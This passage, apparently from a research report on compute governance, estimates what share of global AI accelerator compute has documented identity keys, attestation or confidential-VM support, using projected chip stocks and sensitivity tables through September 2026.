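Chinese authorities may tolerate attestation that protects Chinese customers' data but forbid its use to enforce American export controls. In July 2026 Beijing denounced a plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the US defense bill, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Newsroom America lists facility inspections, companies' own declarations and location signals from the chip as ways to comply with the act. If Congress passes the act, Chinese buyers of licensed H200s might have to accept one of these methods, and Beijing could tell them not to buy. If it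 did, China would add fewer chips with documented keys and probably depend more on Ascends.

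## The share under different definitions

About two-thirds of the world's AI compute is in chips whose makers have documented an identity key. If every accelerator except the A100 class turns out to have one, the share is 99 percent. The share is about 56 percent counting only chips that can attest while working normally, and about a fifth counting only chips that can run a full confidential virtual machine.

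We calculated these percentages, which are for the end of September 2026, from Epoch AI's sales estimates, because Epoch AI doesn't sort chips by their security hardware. None of the works discussed so far gives a comparable share, though a published estimate may exist elsewhere. The nearest figure is Epoch AI's statement that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of total compute. This figure is close to the documented share because Nvidia is the only maker that has documented its keys thoroughly, and it sells very few chips without them.

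### Bringing the stock up to date

Hopper and Blackwell together supply 64 percent of the compute in the installed-base table, and Blackwell alone supplies 37 percent. Both figures are now out of date, since the table's Nvidia data end in October 2025. Before Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, the figures were 61 and 35 percent.

The first step is to extend the table to the end of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives fourth-quarter shipments of 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google and 226,000 for AMD. The table already includes the first weeks of that quarter for Nvidia (about 0.7 million H100e) and Google (about 0.3 million), so only the rest needs to be added. Amazon's and Huawei's figures already run through December.

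This brings the total to 20.4 million H100e, including 3.8 million from TPUs. Epoch AI estimates about 20 million in all, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts TPUs at almost 4 million. The match suggests the addition is right, but it is little evidence that the estimates themselves are accurate, because Voronoi's numbers probably come from Epoch AI's data.

The projection from there to September 2026 rests on five assumptions:

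1. Chipmakers sold 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and quarterly sales then grew at a rate of 2.5 times a year. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found this rate for the period since 2024. It adds 21.8 million H100e in three quarters.
2. TPUs made up 4 million of that. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate 2 million for the third quarter, double the second. The remaining million is a guess for the first quarter, based on the quarter before it.
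3. AMD, Amazon and Huawei kept their fourth-quarter shares of sales, which were 5, 5 and 3 percent.
4. Nvidia sold the rest, 15 million H100e, and all of it was Blackwell or newer.
5. Nobody retired any chips.

| Family | October 2025 (million H100e) | December 2025 | September 2026 | Share in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell and newer | 6.4 | 8.6 | 23.6 | 56% |
| Google TPU | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 18% |
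| Nvidia Hopper | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Total | 17.3 | 20.4 | 42.2 | 100% |

AMD's total is a little lower than the earlier projection implied, because its share of sales slipped in late 2025. The fourth assumption isn't quite right either, since Nvidia may have sold H200s to China this year. If it sold 300,000, 0.7 percentage points would move from the Blackwell row to the Hopper row, and the share of chips with a documented key wouldn't change.

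This projection's total of 33 million H100e for the end of June 2026 could be too low. Epoch AI found that the largest data centers had a capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of 44 million, but the comparison is rough because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. If the total is higher, the additional chips were probably sold recently, which would make Blackwell's share somewhat larger.

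These figures count all delivered chips, including those not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, as Epoch AI assumes, 33 million of the 42 million H100e are running. Blackwell's share of the running chips would be 53 percent instead of 56, because the chips still being installed are mostly newer models.

### Four definitions

The table below applies four definitions to the September 2026 stock. The low, central and high figures differ in which of the poorly documented families they include.

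| Definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip has a certified identity key | 67% | 74% | 99% |
| An outsider can attest it in some supported mode | 61% | 64% | 70% |
| An outsider can attest it in ordinary use | 56% | 56% | 59% |
| It can run a full confidential virtual machine | 11% | 20% | 34% |

**A certified key.** The low figure is Blackwell's 56 percent plus Hopper's 11. The central figure adds AMD's MI350 series and Huawei's Ascends, which probably have keys, although outsiders can't confirm it. Each accounts for a little over 3 percent. The MI350 figure assumes that AMD has sold nothing else since September 2025. The high figure also adds Google's TPUs, Amazon's chips and AMD's older ones, which leaves out only the A100 class.

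The central figure of 74 percent would rise to 90 percent if Google has built keys into its Trillium and Ironwood TPUs. Trillium and newer TPUs supply about 16 percent of the world's compute, and earlier generations only 2 percent. Google designs each generation once, so either every Ironwood has a key or none does. The true share is therefore more likely to be near 74 or 90 percent than halfway between. Google could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing a short description of its hardware.

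**Attestation in some mode.** This share depends on how many Hoppers are in servers with a suitable CPU. The central figure assumes three-quarters and the low figure assumes half, but both fractions are guesses. The high figure assumes all of them are, and adds the MI350 series in case AMD's attestation works and AMD lets outsiders use it.

**Attestation in ordinary use** is the most useful definition for a regular inventory, but it leaves out every Hopper. If Nvidia released an update that let existing Hoppers attest with the confidential-computing modes off, the central figure would rise from 56 to 67 percent.

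The narrow range in this row assumes that the GPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks can attest, which is very probable but unconfirmed. If they can't, and the racks hold four-fifths of all Blackwells, the central figure falls from 56 percent to 11 percent. This assumption matters far more than any other about Nvidia's chips, and it would be easy to test on a single rack.

Errors in counting the chips affect the share less than the uncertainty about undocumented keys does. If the true figures for Hopper and Blackwell were at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges in the October 2025 table and all the other figures were at the top, Hopper and Blackwell would supply 54 percent of the compute instead of 64. With the errors reversed, they would supply 74 percent. The errors are unlikely to all line up like this, and Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in any others. The makers that Epoch AI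 doesn't track could also lower the share. If they supply a tenth of the world's compute and their chips have no keys, today's share is 60 percent instead of 67.

### Confidential virtual machines

The share that can run a full confidential virtual machine depends on the CPUs as much as on the GPUs:

share = h × (Hopper's share) + (1 − r) × (Blackwell's share)

Here h is the fraction of Hoppers in servers with a suitable CPU, and r is the fraction of Blackwells in racks with Grace CPUs, which probably can't run confidential virtual machines. Epoch AI calls the NVL72 "overwhelmingly popular" among Blackwell buyers but doesn't give a percentage, so r is a guess.

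| Blackwells in Grace racks (r) | h = 50% | h = 75% | h = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 31% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| 90% | 11% | 14% | 17% |

The central case assumes that 80 percent of Blackwells are in Grace racks, leaving 20 percent outside them, and that 75 percent of Hoppers are in suitable servers. This gives a share of about 20 percent (0.75 × 11 + 0.2 × 56). The result may be a percentage point too high, because GPUs in Grace racks have a 10 percent higher rated speed than the same GPUs sold separately, and Epoch AI uses the rack figure for both.

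The October 2025 stock gives 28 percent with the same values of h and r. So the share of compute that can run confidential virtual machines has probably fallen over the past year, while the share that can attest in ordinary use rose from 37 to 56 percent. Blackwell caused both changes, since it can attest in ordinary use but mostly ships in Grace racks. Rubin should reverse the decline as it replaces Blackwell.

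If Supermicro and the forum reply are right that Grace racks support confidential computing, r is effectively zero and the share is 64 percent.

### Counting chips instead of compute

All the percentages so far are shares of compute. The next table divides the 9.5 million Nvidia chips that Epoch AI counted through October 2025. The middle column uses each chip's rated power draw, which might be useful to an inspector who knows how much electricity a site receives.

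| Nvidia generation | By number of chips | By rated power | By compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Hopper | 62% | 50% | 41% |
| Blackwell | 27% | 44% | 56% |

One in nine Nvidia chips lacks a usable key. Those chips would matter under a rule that applied to each device separately, but would matter little under a rule about computing capacity. Old chips aren't the only reason that shares by chip count and by compute differ. The H20, which has a key unlike the A100, makes up 16 percent of the chips but only 2 percent of the compute.

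The difference is just as large for all makers together. Hopper and Blackwell supply 64 percent of the compute in the October 2025 table but only 44 percent of the chips, mostly because Google has many small TPUs. An inspector who checked a random sample of the world's accelerators would therefore find undocumented hardware more than half the time.

A separate Epoch AI analysis allows a rough check on the earlier guess that Nvidia sold about a million A100s before the data begin in 2022. Epoch AI found that the computing power of all Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. If the stock grew 2.3-fold during 2022, then 57 percent of the stock at the end of that year was new:

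1 − 1 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 0.57

Nvidia sold about 0.27 million H100e in 2022, so the stock at the end of the year was about 0.48 million, of which 0.2 million was older. The older stock would equal 650,000 A100s if it contained only A100s, but it also included V100s and T4s, so the number of A100s was lower. The guess of a million is therefore probably too high, unless growth in 2022 was slower than average.

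If another 650,000 A100s, or 0.2 million H100e, are counted, the A100 class supplied 3 percent of the world's compute in October 2025 and supplies 1.2 percent now. The addition would have a larger effect on the class's share of Nvidia's chips by number, raising it from 11 percent to about 17 percent.

### Turnover

Old chips lose their share mainly because chipmakers sell so many new ones. By the earlier formula, the share of compute more than t years old is 1 ÷ g^t. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson fitted a long-run growth rate of 3.3 times a year to sales since 2022. At that rate, chips more than a year old supply 30 percent of the total, and chips more than two years old supply 9 percent. At the more recent rate of 2.5, the shares are 40 and 16 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise notes that the last two years of shipments would dominate even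 if chips lasted forever.

Hopper's share of the computing power of all Nvidia's chips has fallen quickly. It was 77 percent in an earlier Epoch AI snapshot and 41 percent by October 2025, only three years after Hopper's first sales. In the earlier snapshot, Epoch AI found that a generation typically falls below half about four years after its introduction. On the projection above, Hopper's share is now about 16 percent.

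Turnover has a limit, though. Call the share of the stock that meets a definition today s, and the share of new sales that meets it n. If the stock grows by a factor g each year, the share after t years is:

n − (n − s) ÷ g^t

For attestation in ordinary use, s was 42 percent at the end of 2025. Since then n has been about 69 percent, which is Nvidia's share of this year's sales on the assumptions above. The stock grew 2.07-fold in nine months, which raised the share to 69 − (69 − 42) ÷ 2.07, or the 56 percent in the table. The share should be about 58 percent by the end of December 2026.

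The share can't rise above n, or about two-thirds, unless another maker documents attestation that outsiders can use. That limit may be falling, since Nvidia made up only about 65 percent of new compute in the third quarter of 2026, while TPUs made up about 22 percent. Replacing old Nvidia chips faster can't make up for this, because nearly all the compute without documented keys comes from other makers.

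For the same reason, A100s are a poor guide to how quickly a gap closes. Nvidia stopped selling them around the end of 2023, so three years of growth in the world's compute have reduced their share. If Ironwood has no identity key, and Google switched all its production tomorrow to an eighth-generation TPU that has one, today's TPUs would fall from 18 percent of the world's compute to 7 percent after one year and 3 percent after two, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year. But that decline can't start until Google stops making Ironwoods.

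### Slower growth and different service lives

The projection's growth rate could be wrong. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may be a lull between chip generations. The next table shows the results if quarterly sales stayed flat after 2025 or grew at the faster long-run rate. In both cases, the TPU estimates stay fixed and the rest are recalculated.

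| Yearly growth in quarterly sales | Stock in September 2026 | Blackwell and newer | With Hopper added | A100 and A800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 million H100e | 48% | 62% | 0.9% |
| 2.5 times | 42 million H100e | 56% | 67% | 0.8% |
| 3.3 times | 46 million H100e | 58% | 69% | 0.7% |

Even with no growth, the share with a documented key changes by only five points. Blackwell's share changes more but is still close to half.

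Service life matters less. Cumulative sales already treat every chip sold since the start of 2022 as still in use, so assuming a longer life would only add the 0.2 million H100e from before 2022, lowering the documented share from 67.0 to 66.7 percent. If every owner instead discarded chips after exactly three years, the total would lose about a million H100e sold before October 2023, including 0.6 million of Hopper and nearly all of the A100 class, and the documented share would rise to 67.3 percent.

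If growth slows a lot in the future, old chips will stay relevant for longer. Hopper's share would take this many years to fall from 11 percent to 1 percent:

t = ln(11) ÷ ln(g)

Today's Hoppers would become a negligible share of installed compute in 2.0 years if the total grows 3.3-fold a year, 2.6 years if it grows 2.5-fold and 5.9 years if it grows 1.5-fold. In the slowest case, most of them would reach six years, the longest service life Epoch AI assumes, before their share became negligible. Nvidia would then have a stronger reason to let them attest in ordinary use.

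### How much of the capability is in use

A chip that can prove its identity may never do so. The only public figure for how many chips do comes from Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, which covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to Stanciuc. That is about 1 percent of the 9.5 million Nvidia chips counted through October 2025, or about 0.6 percent after adding the nearly 7 million that Nvidia has probably sold since then.

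Measured by compute, the share is at most slightly higher than the share of Nvidia's own sales measured by number of GPUs. If the 100,000 enrolled GPUs were all Blackwells, they would supply 250,000 H100e, or 0.6 percent of the compute from all makers. If they were all H100s, they would supply 0.2 percent, and none could attest through the service.

Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies outside the United States will raise these figures, but probably not to anywhere near 56 percent. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and the rule apparently doesn't apply to them. The rest includes Chinese owners, American AI companies and American cloud startups, so full compliance would still leave most of the world's Blackwells outside the service.

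Enrollment misses some uses of the keys. Customers who rent a confidential machine with an H100 can attest it without Fleet Intelligence, and a large cloud company can run Nvidia's local verifier on its own fleet. Neither Nvidia nor the cloud companies have published how often this happens.
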